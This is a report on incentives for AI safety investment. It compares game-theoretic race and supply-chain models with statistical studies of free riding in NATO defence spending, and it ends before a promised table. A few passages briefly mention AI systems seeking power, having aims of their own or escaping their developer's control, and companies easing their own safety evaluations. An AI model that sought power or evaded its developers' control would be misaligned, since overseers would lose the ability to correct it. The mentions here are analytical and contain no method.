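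Assurance of a developer's own model is closer to a private good, because an audit of one company's system reveals little about another's. Customers and regulators may refuse a model without it, so free riding should have little effect on the amount of testing. The quality of that testing is more doubtful. Delaney, Guest and Williams observe in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) that companies may make their evaluations too easy in order to pass them, and that outside testers may do the same to win business. A developer can get the commercial benefit from a lenient test, while the protection from a strict one goes largely to the public.

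People disagree about standards because the word covers two things. A common format for incident reports is a coordination good, like a standard for measuring time, and a developer that ignores it mainly inconveniences itself. A rule that requires months of testing is expensive to follow, so a developer may gain by ignoring it. Blomquist and colleagues put standards for safety assessment among the goods that depend on total effort, and warn that developers may move to places with lighter rules. If one such developer could cause a disaster, these standards are better described as a weakest-link good, which depends on the developer that does the least.

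Holding back a release is the hardest case because the private return is often negative. If each unit of delay costs the developer $1 million and also moves $500,000 of sales to its rivals, the largest developer in the three-developer example would stop at four units instead of six. The best total would still be ten, because the rivals gain the sales it loses. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) similarly argues that the burden of robustness falls on those who slow development or limit deployment, while the benefits spread widely. It argues that companies will resist such measures unless the rules seem fair and apply consistently to their competitors.

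The benefit of one developer's restraint depends on the kind of danger. If every release adds some risk, one developer's delay helps everyone, and the others can free ride on it. If any single release could cause the whole disaster, two developers achieve nothing by waiting while a third goes ahead. Each developer then has a reason to wait only if it can see that the others are waiting, so inspection matters more than money.

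### Safety work that improves the product

One objection is that companies will pay for most of this work anyway, because safer products are better products. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that a risky release can damage a company's reputation and its users' trust, which may create a stronger incentive in the long run than competition does in the short run. In Tsoy's example, a travel agency's chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Their complaints hurt the agency, so it will pay for a more reliable model. In Tsoy's model, businesses that compete for customers generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profits.

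There is also evidence that common measures of safety overlap with measures of general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared 26 chat models' results on safety benchmarks with a capability score based on twelve standard tests. The correlation was 78.7 percent for MT-Bench, a conversation test that the paper classed as a measure of alignment, compared with an average of 67.5 percent among the capability tests themselves. If safety scores rise whenever a company builds a more capable model, the company does not need encouragement from its partners to raise them.

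This evidence only partly supports the sceptic. MT-Bench measures whether a model gives answers that people like, which reveals little about whether the model could help a terrorist or escape its developer's control. Ren and colleagues regard the overlap as a fault in the benchmarks, because it lets companies present ordinary progress as safety work. Tsoy's model covers minor errors and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks, where precautions may never pay for themselves.

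Delaney and colleagues provide a rough test of whether companies favour safety research that benefits them commercially. They sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 by type of research, and assessed how each type would affect a company's reputation, its compliance with regulation and the usefulness of its products. Research on learning from human feedback, which makes chatbots more helpful, accounted for 31 papers. Only three papers dealt with AI systems' tendency to seek power, and curbing it might make products less useful. None dealt with controlling systems that may have aims of their own, or with risks from interactions between AI systems.

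The pattern fits the joint product model, with an important exception. Nineteen papers were about interpretability, whose commercial benefits are indirect and uncertain. Anthropic wrote most of them, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its history and values may explain this better than its commercial interests do. Counting papers may also understate the imbalance in spending, since companies have good reason to keep their most profitable methods secret.

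Spending on product safety can also hide free riding in a company's accounts. Suppose a developer spends $50 million on making its chatbot more reliable and $2 million on research into catastrophic risks, then ends the research because a rival has begun similar work. Its reported safety budget falls by less than 4 percent, although it has stopped funding the part that other developers most need it to share.

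## Models of safety spending by rival developers

Military allies rarely gain when one of them grows weaker, but competing AI developers often do. The alliance model leaves this rivalry out.

In the three-developer example, the largest developer buys six units of shared research and does not mind that the other two use them for free. If it instead counts every dollar its rivals gain as a 25-cent loss to itself, it buys only five. The next unit is then worth 6/G million dollars minus a quarter of the rivals' 4/G million, or 5/G million.

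Rivalry also changes how a developer responds to other developers' caution. Allies spend less when a partner spends more, but a developer whose rival tests for longer may do the same or use the delay to pull ahead.

### Racing for a single prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winning system works with a probability equal to its team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 minus the teams' "enmity" to the others, so at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

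Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, capability varies between 0 and 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. A team that lowers its safety level by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by one point. The value of winning equals the probability that its system works. Lowering safety also adds one point of disaster risk in the half of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, each would have won anyway only a fifth of the time, so it bears less of the risk it adds, and the safety level falls to a fifth. In general, the safety level is µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where µ is the range of capability, e is enmity and n is the number of teams.

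The table gives the chance of disaster under their formulas when capability varies between 0 and 1.

| What teams know | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Only their own | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. Adding teams usually raises it, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

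Knowledge of capabilities also raises the risk. When all capabilities are public, the leading team needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the runner-up, so its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams. It can therefore be careful when its lead is large, but takes hardly any precautions when a rival is close.

The model contains no shared safety research for teams to free ride on. The only drawback of precautions is that they slow a team down. A team without enmity would take all of them, because it would be just as satisfied if another team succeeded. The shortfall in safety therefore comes entirely from rivalry.

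### Rivals that can respond to each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their precautions once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. The safe level of capability rises at a fixed rate, whatever the firms do. If the more advanced firm exceeds that level, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

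Each firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's. The safe level of capability rises at a speed g, where 1 is the fastest that a firm can develop. If the danger from racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, they can, and racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium. Between these thresholds either outcome is possible, and the firms may race even though both would prefer the safe pace. This middle range has a width of (1 − g)β, so it is wider when a rival's progress hurts a firm more. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, it runs from 0.5 to 1.

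Here, knowing a rival's progress helps firms keep to a safe pace. If firms can hide new models for some time before deploying them, a firm that speeds up can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of danger, firms may keep to a safe pace only if they can't hide models for long. Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about knowing a rival's progress because the teams in their model can't respond to what they learn. Disclosure is therefore more likely to help a coalition whose members can slow down together and would stop doing so if one of them cheated.

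*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, examines what would make developers more likely to cooperate on safety. In their analysis, a developer decides whether to maintain an acceptable level of safety investment based on the payoffs and the probability that its rival will cooperate. Cooperation is more likely when developers trust each other, gain a lot if both are careful, and lose a lot if both are careless. It is also more likely when a developer loses little by being careful alone and gains little by exploiting a careful rival.

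Suppose two developers earn $10 million each if both are careful and $4 million each if neither is. If only one is careful, it earns $2 million and the careless one earns $12 million. Each developer earns more by being careless whatever the other does, so trusting the other to be careful doesn't help. Now suppose that customers leave a careless developer when they have a safer alternative, so that it earns $8 million instead of $12 million. Each developer will then be careful if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to be careful too. If being careful alone earned $3 million instead of $2 million, the probability would only have to be more than one in three.

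Askell and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, safety investment is a matter of degree and a developer may neglect it unintentionally. They also assume that arriving first brings at least a moderate advantage, which may be wrong, since latecomers can free ride on the leader's research. They first recommend correcting mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that developers' interests conflict more than they do. This would do little when developers' interests do conflict.

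### How much of a race is free riding

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* uses an illustrative scenario to estimate how much of a race comes from disregard of shared danger, which resembles free riding, and how much comes from competition for the prize. In the scenario, three laboratories start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and race towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. A common limit on research, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk to 6 percent.

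If speed did not affect who won the prize, the risk would be 12 percent, which suggests that the contest accounts for about 91 percent of the difference. If each laboratory took full account of the danger from its own research but still competed for the prize, the risk would be 33 percent, and the contest's share would be 39 percent. The contest and the disregard of shared danger reinforce each other, so the contest's share depends on which is removed first. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. In a milder scenario, where racing carries a 25 percent risk, the contest's average share is 44 percent, and the disregard of shared danger matters more.

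These percentages depend on strong assumptions. The model assumes that racing laboratories devote half their computing power to capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that result. The 75 percent risk is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

If one laboratory slows to the jointly best pace, the other two also slow down, from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. A free rider would instead relax its own efforts. The risk falls to 57 percent, but this reduction is only about a quarter of what a rule binding all three would achieve. With a smaller prize, a slight slowdown by one laboratory could lead the others to speed up.

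In this model, the laboratories respond to extra safety research by racing faster, which is more like free riding. If all three raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of their computing power, the risk would fall only to 54 percent. With a common speed limit as well, the risk would fall to 4 percent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit, so in the model it does not slow the race.

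### Races between states

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two equal players, such as the United States and China, whose systems become safer the longer they wait to deploy them. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) allows more than two players, and its payoffs show why even a very large shared danger may not stop them from racing.

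Suppose a system is worth $100 billion if it works, with four fifths going to the player who deploys first and a fifth to the other. Deploying first costs $10 billion, and there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster that costs each player $1 trillion. The first player can expect to lose $38 billion and the second to lose $82 billion. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but a player who expects the other to go ahead does better by going first. The risk of disaster doesn't affect that choice, because a disaster costs a player the same whoever causes it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms do respond to greater danger, because a firm that waits can expect its rival to wait too.

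In the same paper, any two participants can strike a deal that makes both their projects more valuable. The paper treats such deals as unprofitable under present conditions, so it does not predict that a coalition will form by itself.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses a simpler formula, in which a state's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its opponent's. If alignment work slows capability growth, each state does as little of it as possible. The formula almost guarantees this result because it gives no weight to safety. Even a state that did not care about its opponent would cut alignment work to increase its own capability.

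In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models play the companies in a simulated race. Safe development moves a company forward 1 step per round and unsafe development 1.5, but repeated unsafe choices raise the chance that it loses everything it has earned. The language models adopted more extreme strategies than people did. Each company's risk falls only on itself, so the game tests corner-cutting rather than free riding.

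### Safety spending along the supply chain

Developers also depend on the businesses that build products with their models. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a provider that develops a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The provider and specialist first agree how to divide the revenue, then the provider invests in safety, and then the specialist adds to that investment.

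In a simple version, revenue in millions of dollars equals the final safety level, and each firm's cost, also in millions, is the square of the safety it adds. If the firms split revenue equally, each adds 0.25, for a total of 0.5, and earns a profit of $187,500. If a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, the provider can do nothing and leave the specialist to supply all 0.49, since the specialist still makes about $5,000 and would make nothing if it gave up. The provider's profit rises to $245,000, and the product is less safe than without the rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any fixed division of revenue that gives both firms a share, some weak minimum safety requirement on the specialist alone has this effect.

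The provider free rides on spending that the law requires of the specialist. Safety floors for both firms prevent this. If the provider must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, final safety doubles and each firm earns $250,000. Both gain because neither can back out of the higher investment once the other has paid for its part.

Tsoy models one AI provider and several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots give bad legal advice. The provider first decides how much safety training to pay for, which improves the model for every agency. It then negotiates a fee with each agency separately. The agencies can pay for further training on their own data before they compete for customers. Training reduces errors, with diminishing returns. Errors cost the agencies money but not the provider, so the provider gains from a safer model only through higher fees.

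Suppose extra training would save each of four agencies $1 million. If the provider can capture half of these savings in fees, it will spend at most $2 million on the training, although the agencies together would save $4 million. The agencies would be willing to pay the provider to do more, but each negotiates alone, and only after the provider has decided how much to spend. The provider may therefore invest too little, for much the same reason that a member of an alliance does.

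The agencies, by contrast, tend to invest more than would maximise the industry's profit, because a more reliable chatbot also helps an agency take customers from the others, which is no gain to the industry as a whole. With four agencies and moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a given cut in an agency's costs is worth twice as much to that agency as to the industry. Askell and colleagues describe price wars as a collective action problem that benefits customers, and this competition over safety is similar. The agencies in this example still invest less than would be best for them and their customers combined.

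These results apply only to lower-impact errors, which become predictably less frequent as training data grows. They give no reason to expect developers to spend enough on preventing catastrophic risks.

Tsoy also finds that a weak safety floor does no harm, and attributes the disagreement with Laufer and colleagues to the latter's simplified costs and treatment of competition and bargaining. The difference in costs explains much of the disagreement. In Laufer and colleagues' model, each further step costs the specialist more than the last, counting from wherever the provider stopped. An unregulated specialist therefore adds 0.25 however little the provider has done, and only a floor forces it to make up for the provider's neglect. In Tsoy's model, every additional piece of training data costs the same, so even without regulation an agency tops up the provider's work to the level it wants,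 and a floor below that level changes nothing.

The two models also differ in when the firms agree on terms. In Tsoy's model, the provider negotiates its fees after it has invested, so it can charge less if it has invested less. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firms fix their shares of the revenue before they invest. Weak rules are therefore more likely to backfire where providers and their customers agree on terms before the safety work begins.

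### Agreement and disagreement with the alliance model

Most of these models, like the alliance model, predict that developers acting independently will provide too little safety, though Tsoy's agencies are a partial exception. There is also some support for the alliance model's prediction that the strongest members do the most. Armstrong and colleagues' more capable teams take more precautions if they know their own capability. In Fudenberg and Koh's cooperative equilibrium, a leader that is not too far beyond the safe level may wait while the other firm catches up. But these leaders are careful because their advantage allows it, and they may become less careful if it shrinks, whereas the largest member in the alliance model contributes because it values the good most.

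In the race models, an additional racer usually increases the danger, unlike in the alliance model, where an additional ally slightly increases the total supply of a shared good. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the risk of catastrophe is 53 percent with two laboratories, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four.

The models disagree about how a developer responds when others do more for safety. In Tsoy's model, agencies cut their own spending when the provider spends more, as allies do, while in racing models a laboratory may slow down when a rival does. Both responses could occur in the same coalition, with members spending less on research they can share and taking more time over their own releases. These results come from models with assumed payoffs, not from measurements of what developers spend on safety.

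## Statistical tests of free riding in NATO

Researchers can test the theory of alliances on real budgets because NATO has published its members' defence spending under a common definition since 1963. The definition covers what a national government pays for its own forces, for other allies' forces and for the alliance as a whole, but excludes civil defence. A coalition of AI developers would need similar accounts before researchers could test its members for free riding in the same way.

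### The 1966 correlation

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the exploitation hypothesis on 1964 figures for 14 NATO members. They expected larger economies to spend a larger share of income on defence. The United States had the largest economy and spent 9.0 percent of its gross national product on defence, while Luxembourg had the smallest and spent 1.7 percent.

"An Economic Theory of Alliances" (1966) ranked NATO members by the size of their economies and again by the share they spent on defence. Members with larger economies tended to spend a larger share. The correlation between the rankings was 0.49, where 1 means they match exactly, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. If size and share were unrelated, a correlation that high would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time. The result held after allowing for differences in income per head.

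With only 14 countries, one or two can change the result. Portugal, which was fighting colonial wars, had the second-smallest economy but the second-highest defence share. Leaving Portugal out raises the correlation to 0.73. Leaving out the United States instead lowers it to 0.36, which could well be due to chance, but leaving out both gives 0.65. Larger members therefore tended to spend a larger share on defence in 1964, even with the United States excluded, and Portugal was the main exception.

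The correlation does not explain why large states spent more. Plümper and Neumayer (2015) point out in *Free-riding in alliances* that large states have wider military interests than small ones. The United States has troops in about 150 countries and owns roughly 80 percent of the world's aircraft carriers, whereas Denmark has few military interests beyond the North Atlantic and north-western Europe. The United States would spend a larger share of its income on its military than Denmark even if NATO did not exist. Countries also differ in their history and in whether they rely on conscripts or professional soldiers.

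The United States' large share of allied defence spending does not by itself show that its allies free ride. The Cato Institute (2023), an American think tank critical of US commitments abroad, calculates that since about 1960 the United States has on average produced 36 percent of the combined GDP of itself and its allies but accounted for more than 61 percent of their combined defence spending. Some of that money paid for wars and bases that did little to protect Europe. A large AI company may similarly spend a bigger share of its revenue on safety because it has more products to test, whether or not smaller firms rely on its research.

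### The correlation fades

The link between size and spending weakened soon after Olson and Zeckhauser published their test. Plümper and Neumayer report that Todd Sandler and John Forbes (1980) calculated a correlation of 0.32 for 1960 and 0.10 for 1975, and found it was no longer statistically significant after 1967. Sandler and Forbes attributed the decline to NATO's shift towards conventional troops.

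In a 1994 study of the years 1950 to 1986, John Oneal and Paul Diehl allowed for more influences, including Soviet military spending, tension between the superpowers and each ally's recent military disputes. They used regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed. The estimated effect of economic size fell by about three quarters after 1967, from 0.21 to 0.05, but did not disappear. They also found that smaller allies responded less to Soviet spending than larger ones did.

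The decline in the correlation fits the joint product model, but like the strong correlation in 1964, it could have other explanations. Britain, for example, withdrew most of its forces from bases east of Suez around 1971, which would have reduced its defence needs whatever its allies did. The weak correlation in 1975 therefore did not prove that free riding had ended.

### Changes in spending during the Cold War

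Plümper and Neumayer tried to avoid the problem by studying how fast the military budgets of 12 of America's allies grew from 1956 to 1988, instead of how large they were. Overseas interests help explain why Britain spent more than Denmark, but they are less likely to explain why British spending grew faster in one year than in another.

For each ally, they estimated how much its spending growth changed with each percentage point of growth in American spending. They estimated the response to Soviet spending in the same way, using only years when Soviet spending grew faster than American spending. The estimates control for economic growth, armed conflicts and the ally's initial level of spending, among other things.

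Plümper and Neumayer call an ally a free rider if its two responses add up to less than 1. An ally that fully matched American growth and ignored Soviet growth would score 1. So would an ally that ignored American growth but fully matched Soviet growth whenever the Soviet Union was pulling ahead, because it would be doing its part to stop the military balance from shifting. The table gives their estimates.

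| Ally | Response to US growth | Response to faster Soviet growth | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 0.34 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| West Germany | −0.08 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Norway | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Denmark | −0.06 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Italy | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Greece | −0.07 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Netherlands | −0.18 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Canada | 0.12 | −0.27 | −0.15 |
| Belgium | −0.28 | 0.12 | −0.16 |
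| Turkey | −0.40 | 0.21 | −0.19 |
| France | −0.13 | −0.12 | −0.25 |
| Britain | −0.07 | −0.30 | −0.36 |

Only Portugal scores above 1, and it was a dictatorship for most of the period. In its democratic years, it also counts as a free rider. West Germany is a doubtful case because its score rises above 1 when the estimates exclude the main years of the Vietnam War. The other ten allies remain free riders in every alternative version that included them.

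The scores do not support the prediction that smaller allies free ride more. Britain and France, which have two of the largest economies, have the lowest scores, while Norway and Denmark are near the top. The correlation between an ally's free riding and its average GDP is 0.10, or −0.12 without Portugal, and neither figure differs meaningfully from zero.

Geography predicted free riding better. With Portugal excluded, allies that bordered a Warsaw Pact country, or lay within 150 miles of one by sea, free rode less (a correlation of −0.72), as did allies with capitals closer to Moscow. However, this sample has only 11 countries, and Turkey is a large exception. It bordered the Soviet Union itself but has one of the lowest scores.

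The threshold of 1 is also demanding. An ally that did not respond to either superpower's spending would score 0, and Plümper and Neumayer would class it as a free rider even though its partners' spending had no effect on its own. The alliance model predicts that an ally will spend less when a partner spends more, and the response to growth in American spending is a closer measure of this. Only the Netherlands, Belgium, France and Turkey clearly slowed their spending growth when American spending grew faster. Portugal and Canada clearly increased theirs faster too, and the other six showed little response.

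Plümper and Neumayer acknowledge that their test can also miss free riders. An ally that began with a tiny military budget could match the growth rate of the American budget every year and never count as a free rider, even though it always contributed very little.

The political scientist Glenn Palmer had reached a different conclusion about size in 1990, finding that the larger European allies responded more strongly to increases in US defence spending than the smaller ones did. Both groups raised the share of GDP they spent on defence when the United States did, but by less than it did. Palmer explained this as bargaining, in which allies that deal with each other year after year may each do a little more in return for their partners' efforts, even if each would do less in a single encounter. He left out Soviet spending, so some of what he measured may have been a shared reaction to the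 Soviet Union.

### Responses to the budgets of all allies

More recent studies estimate how each ally's military spending responds to the spending of all the others. George and Sandler (2018), in *Demand for military spending in NATO, 1968–2015*, gave more weight to the spending of nearby allies, whose troops could help more quickly. They measured nearness by shared borders in one version and by distance in another, and estimated the responses for the whole period, for the years after 1991, and for the years after 1999. They found widespread free riding in all three periods.

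George and Sandler also extended the analysis back to 1950 and found that distance between allies mattered only after 1974. This fits the shift towards conventional troops, since a tank division in Germany is much more useful to Belgium than to Portugal. Their 2022 study again found that allies spent less when others spent more.

Neither study established how large the effect was. Kuokštytė and Kuokštis (2024), in *A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending*, tried to measure it for 27 allies between 1975 and 2021. They also gave more weight to nearby allies, but added each country's previous-year spending to the model. An ally may take years to respond fully to its partners, because governments cannot easily dismiss soldiers or cancel half-built ships, and so military budgets change slowly.

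When all of an ally's partners raised their spending by 1 percent, the ally cut its own by about 0.016 percent in the same year. Omitting the previous year's spending from the model would have raised this estimate to 0.046 percent. If the partners' increase was permanent, the ally's cumulative cut over 15 years reached between 0.21 and 0.31 percent, depending on the period studied.

If all its partners permanently raised their defence spending by 10 percent, an ally with a $10 billion defence budget would cut its own spending by about $16 million in the first year and by a total of $210 million to $310 million over 15 years. Kuokštytė and Kuokštis conclude that free riding is more serious than earlier estimates implied. It is still much weaker than in the simplest version of the theory, in which one of the two identical developers described earlier would cut its safety research by 0.9 percent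 if the other raised its own by 1 percent. The cut would be larger with more partners.

The estimate held when the analysis left out the United States, treated it as every ally's nearest neighbour, or accounted for Russian military spending. It also held when the analysis included host countries' support for American troops, a rough measure of pressure from Washington. However, the method weights partners by distance, not size, so a 1 percent spending increase by a small country counts as much as a 1 percent increase by an equally distant large one. The estimate therefore describes how an ally responds when its partners in general spend more, not how many dollars it cuts for each dollar they add.

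If developers in an AI coalition behaved the same way, each would respond to a general increase in safety spending by spending slightly less than it otherwise would, but most of the increase would remain. An evaluation after one year would find almost no free riding, because most of the response would come later.

### Why the findings differ

Alley (2021), in *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances*, studied 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007, not just NATO. He compared each member's share of its alliance's combined GDP with changes in its military spending. If small members free ride on large ones, those with a small share should increase their spending less. Alley found little evidence that they did. He suggests that allies' security may not be purely a public good, or that members bargain over who pays.

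More recent results from NATO are similar. Pedersen and Ohrt found that the size of a member's GDP did not determine the share of it spent on defence between 2009 and 2019. Members with exposed borders spent more. Selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that apply only to the member concerned, reduced but did not end free riding by small allies.

These studies test different predictions, so they contradict one another less than they seem to. George and Sandler, like Kuokštytė and Kuokštis, find that allies spend less when their partners spend more. Alley, and Pedersen and Ohrt, find little sign that small members carry less of the burden for their size. Plümper and Neumayer test both predictions and get the same results. Only the evidence from before about 1968 gives much support to the idea that small members free ride most.

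Estimates of free riding also depend on which alliances are studied. In NATO between 1955 and 1988, the United States accounted for about 68 percent of military spending, and no other member for more than 7.4 percent. If Denmark had halved its budget, the alliance's total would have fallen by less than half a percent, and the United States could easily have made up the difference. When two allies are of similar size, neither has a much larger partner to make up for its cuts. A coalition of three or four leading AI developers may be more like such a pair than like NATO, in which case estimates from NATO would overstate its free riding.

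Shared danger makes free riding hard to detect in any alliance. Suppose a new enemy missile makes every ally want to spend 5 percent more on defence, but each trims that increase by 1 percentage point because the others are spending more. Every budget then rises by 4 percent, and an observer who ignored the missile would conclude that allies encourage one another to spend. This problem may have biased Palmer's results. Researchers can correct part of the bias by including the enemy's spending, but they cannot observe how threatened a government feels.

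American spending on the Vietnam War largely avoids this problem, because it had little to do with the danger in Europe. But it also did little for Europe's defence, so the allies had little reason to respond to it.

Bargaining is a rival explanation for some of these patterns. Fang and Ramsay argue in *Outside Options and Burden Sharing* that the economic theory has difficulty explaining the spending of America's allies in the 1970s and 1980s. They look instead at members' outside options, meaning what each could do without an agreement with its partners. A country that could turn elsewhere for protection has less reason to accept a large share of the cost, even if it values security highly. Outside options may matter more among AI developers, because a company can leave a safety coalition far more easily than a country can change its location.

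### The 2 percent pledge and Russia's invasions

NATO's defence ministers agreed in 2006 that members should spend 2 percent of GDP on defence. Only three of 27 members did so in 2014, according to *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026), a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS. The count excludes Iceland, which has no armed forces. The target had achieved very little. Governments had adopted it without an urgent threat, and there was no penalty for missing it.

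Russia annexed Crimea in early 2014. At a summit in Wales later that year, heads of government themselves adopted the 2 percent target. Spending then began to rise, but comparing the years before and after 2014 cannot separate the effect of the pledge from that of the annexation that prompted it.

The years since 2014 are more informative, because the danger grew while the target stayed almost the same. Between 2014 and 2022, the European members and Canada increased their spending by 33 percent after inflation, or about 3.6 percent a year. Only seven of 29 members met the target in 2022. Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine that February, and over the next three years the same group's spending rose by 54 percent, or about 15 percent a year. NATO's leaders reworded the target in 2023 to make 2 percent a minimum, but that change was too small to explain a fourfold increase in the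 growth rate.

The United States increased its defense spending by nearly $59 billion between 2022 and 2025. Every ally except Greece spent more after inflation, and Germany alone added over $40 billion, whereas a pure free rider would have used the American increase to save money. The response to Russia outweighed any free riding, although the allies might have spent still more if the United States had not increased its spending.

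The members that increased their spending most are also those that feel most threatened. The National's *Which Nato allies spend the most on defence* (2026) lists Poland, Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia, Norway and Denmark among the countries with the largest increases in defence spending as a share of GDP over the past decade. All members made the same pledge, so it does not explain why these countries went so far beyond it.

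The 2 percent target apparently did matter to countries that felt less threatened. Ten allies reported spending between 2.00 and 2.05 percent of GDP in 2025, according to the German broadcaster DW. They included Belgium, Canada, France, Italy, Portugal and Spain, and none of the ten has a land border with Russia. Fear alone probably did not bring so many governments to almost the same figure. The target seems to have raised spending in countries that would otherwise have spent less, while countries near Russia exceeded it for other reasons.

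Some of those figures were too high. NATO's estimates in March 2026, which relied partly on governments' plans, showed every member with armed forces at 2 percent or more in 2025. *Defence Spending* (2026), an analysis by the Estonian research centre ICDS, reports that by July, data on actual spending had reduced the figures to 1.86 percent for Czechia, 1.57 percent for Slovenia and 1.48 percent for Albania. All three had been among the ten members just above 2 percent. NATO had reportedly asked them to resubmit parts of their data.

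An AI coalition that asked its members to devote, for example, 5 percent of their computing power to safety could expect similar behaviour. Members that worried little about the risks would probably stop at 5 percent, and some would reach it by relabelling other work. The coalition would need a common definition of safety work and access to records of what members had done, since they might never carry out their plans.

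### Threats of abandonment

Every American president from Eisenhower to Biden complained about allied defence spending, according to the Cato Institute, yet the United States' share of alliance spending stayed well above its share of alliance GDP. A believable threat to withdraw changes what an ally gains by spending, which complaints alone do not, because an ally that expects less American protection has more reason to pay for its own. In the theory's terms, the ally moves along its reaction curve before the United States has cut its spending.

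Olson and Zeckhauser thought a threat of abandonment would be hard to believe, but the threats of 2026 were more limited and therefore more credible. In June, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, criticised members that had failed to show a credible path to their spending targets. He announced a six-month review of American forces and bases in Europe, and said the United States would make its "annual NATO dues" depend on whether other countries met their targets.

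Czechia shows both the effect of this pressure and its limits. Its prime minister, Andrej Babiš, told the *Financial Times* that the country would probably miss the 2 percent target again in 2026 because of its budget deficit. The Czech news site Týden.cz reports in *Rutte potvrdil, že Česko loni nesplnilo závazek dávat na obranu dvě procenta* (2026) that he still expected an advantage at the coming summit in Ankara as one of President Trump's last supporters among European leaders. Nieuws.nl's *NAVO-uitgaven 2026* (2026) reports that Czechia and Albania raised their planned spending under heavy pressure before the summit, and that NATO now expected both to pass 2 percent narrowly.

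For Czechia, that meant an increase of less than 0.2 percent of GDP. The case fits Zeckhauser's later view that the largest member can press others into paying more when the sums are small. American pressure is also hard to separate from pressure by other allies, or from a government's wish to avoid embarrassment at a summit.

DW reports that spending by the European members and Canada grew by more than 19 percent in 2025 for the second year in a row. The 2024 increase came before Trump returned to office, so his second presidency cannot have caused it. Governments may have been preparing for his return, but they were also two years into a major war in Europe. We cannot tell from these figures how much of the increase came from fear of Russia and how much from doubt about the United States. Each fear strengthens the other, since a country near Russia has the most to lose if American troops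 leave.

### The Hague target

At a summit in The Hague in June 2025, NATO's members replaced the 2 percent target with a target of 5 percent of GDP by 2035. This includes at least 3.5 percent for core defence and up to 1.5 percent for related purposes such as protecting infrastructure and computer networks. Each government must submit annual plans for reaching the target, which the 2014 pledge did not require. Members will review the arrangement in 2029. Spain obtained an exemption and refuses to spend more than 2.1 percent.

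Spending has not accelerated since the summit. NATO's figures put spending by the European members and Canada at about $634 billion in 2026, up about 11 percent from roughly $571 billion in 2025 (both in 2021 prices). The increase the year before was nearly 20 percent. Growth in 2026 was still large, and a target with a deadline ten years away may reasonably take longer to show results. But the 2026 budgets were the first that governments drew up after the summit, and there is no sign in them that the new target by itself raised spending faster than the war already had.

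NATO members have progressed fastest on the easiest part of their spending target. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) reports that five members are on course to reach 3.5 percent of GDP for core defence in 2026, while 17 are on course to reach 1.5 percent for related purposes.

The governments of the larger economies have very different plans for military spending. Germany has exempted defence from its constitutional limit on borrowing and intends to more than double its military budget by 2030, to over €200 billion. The Star's *NATO defence push already strains Europe's budgets* (2026) reports that France, which spends about 2 percent of GDP, aims for only 2.5 percent by the end of the decade. Spain plans to spend much of its new money on technologies that also have civilian uses. The defence intelligence company Janes forecasts that members other than the United States will spend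 an average of only 2.5 percent of GDP in 2030, halfway to the deadline.

### Who pays most in 2026

NATO expects five members to spend more than 3.5 percent of GDP on defense in 2026: Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Greece. It expects only Slovenia to remain below 2 percent. NATO as a whole spends about 2.9 percent of its combined GDP, so a member that spends that share pays in proportion to the size of its economy. The table compares several members with this standard.

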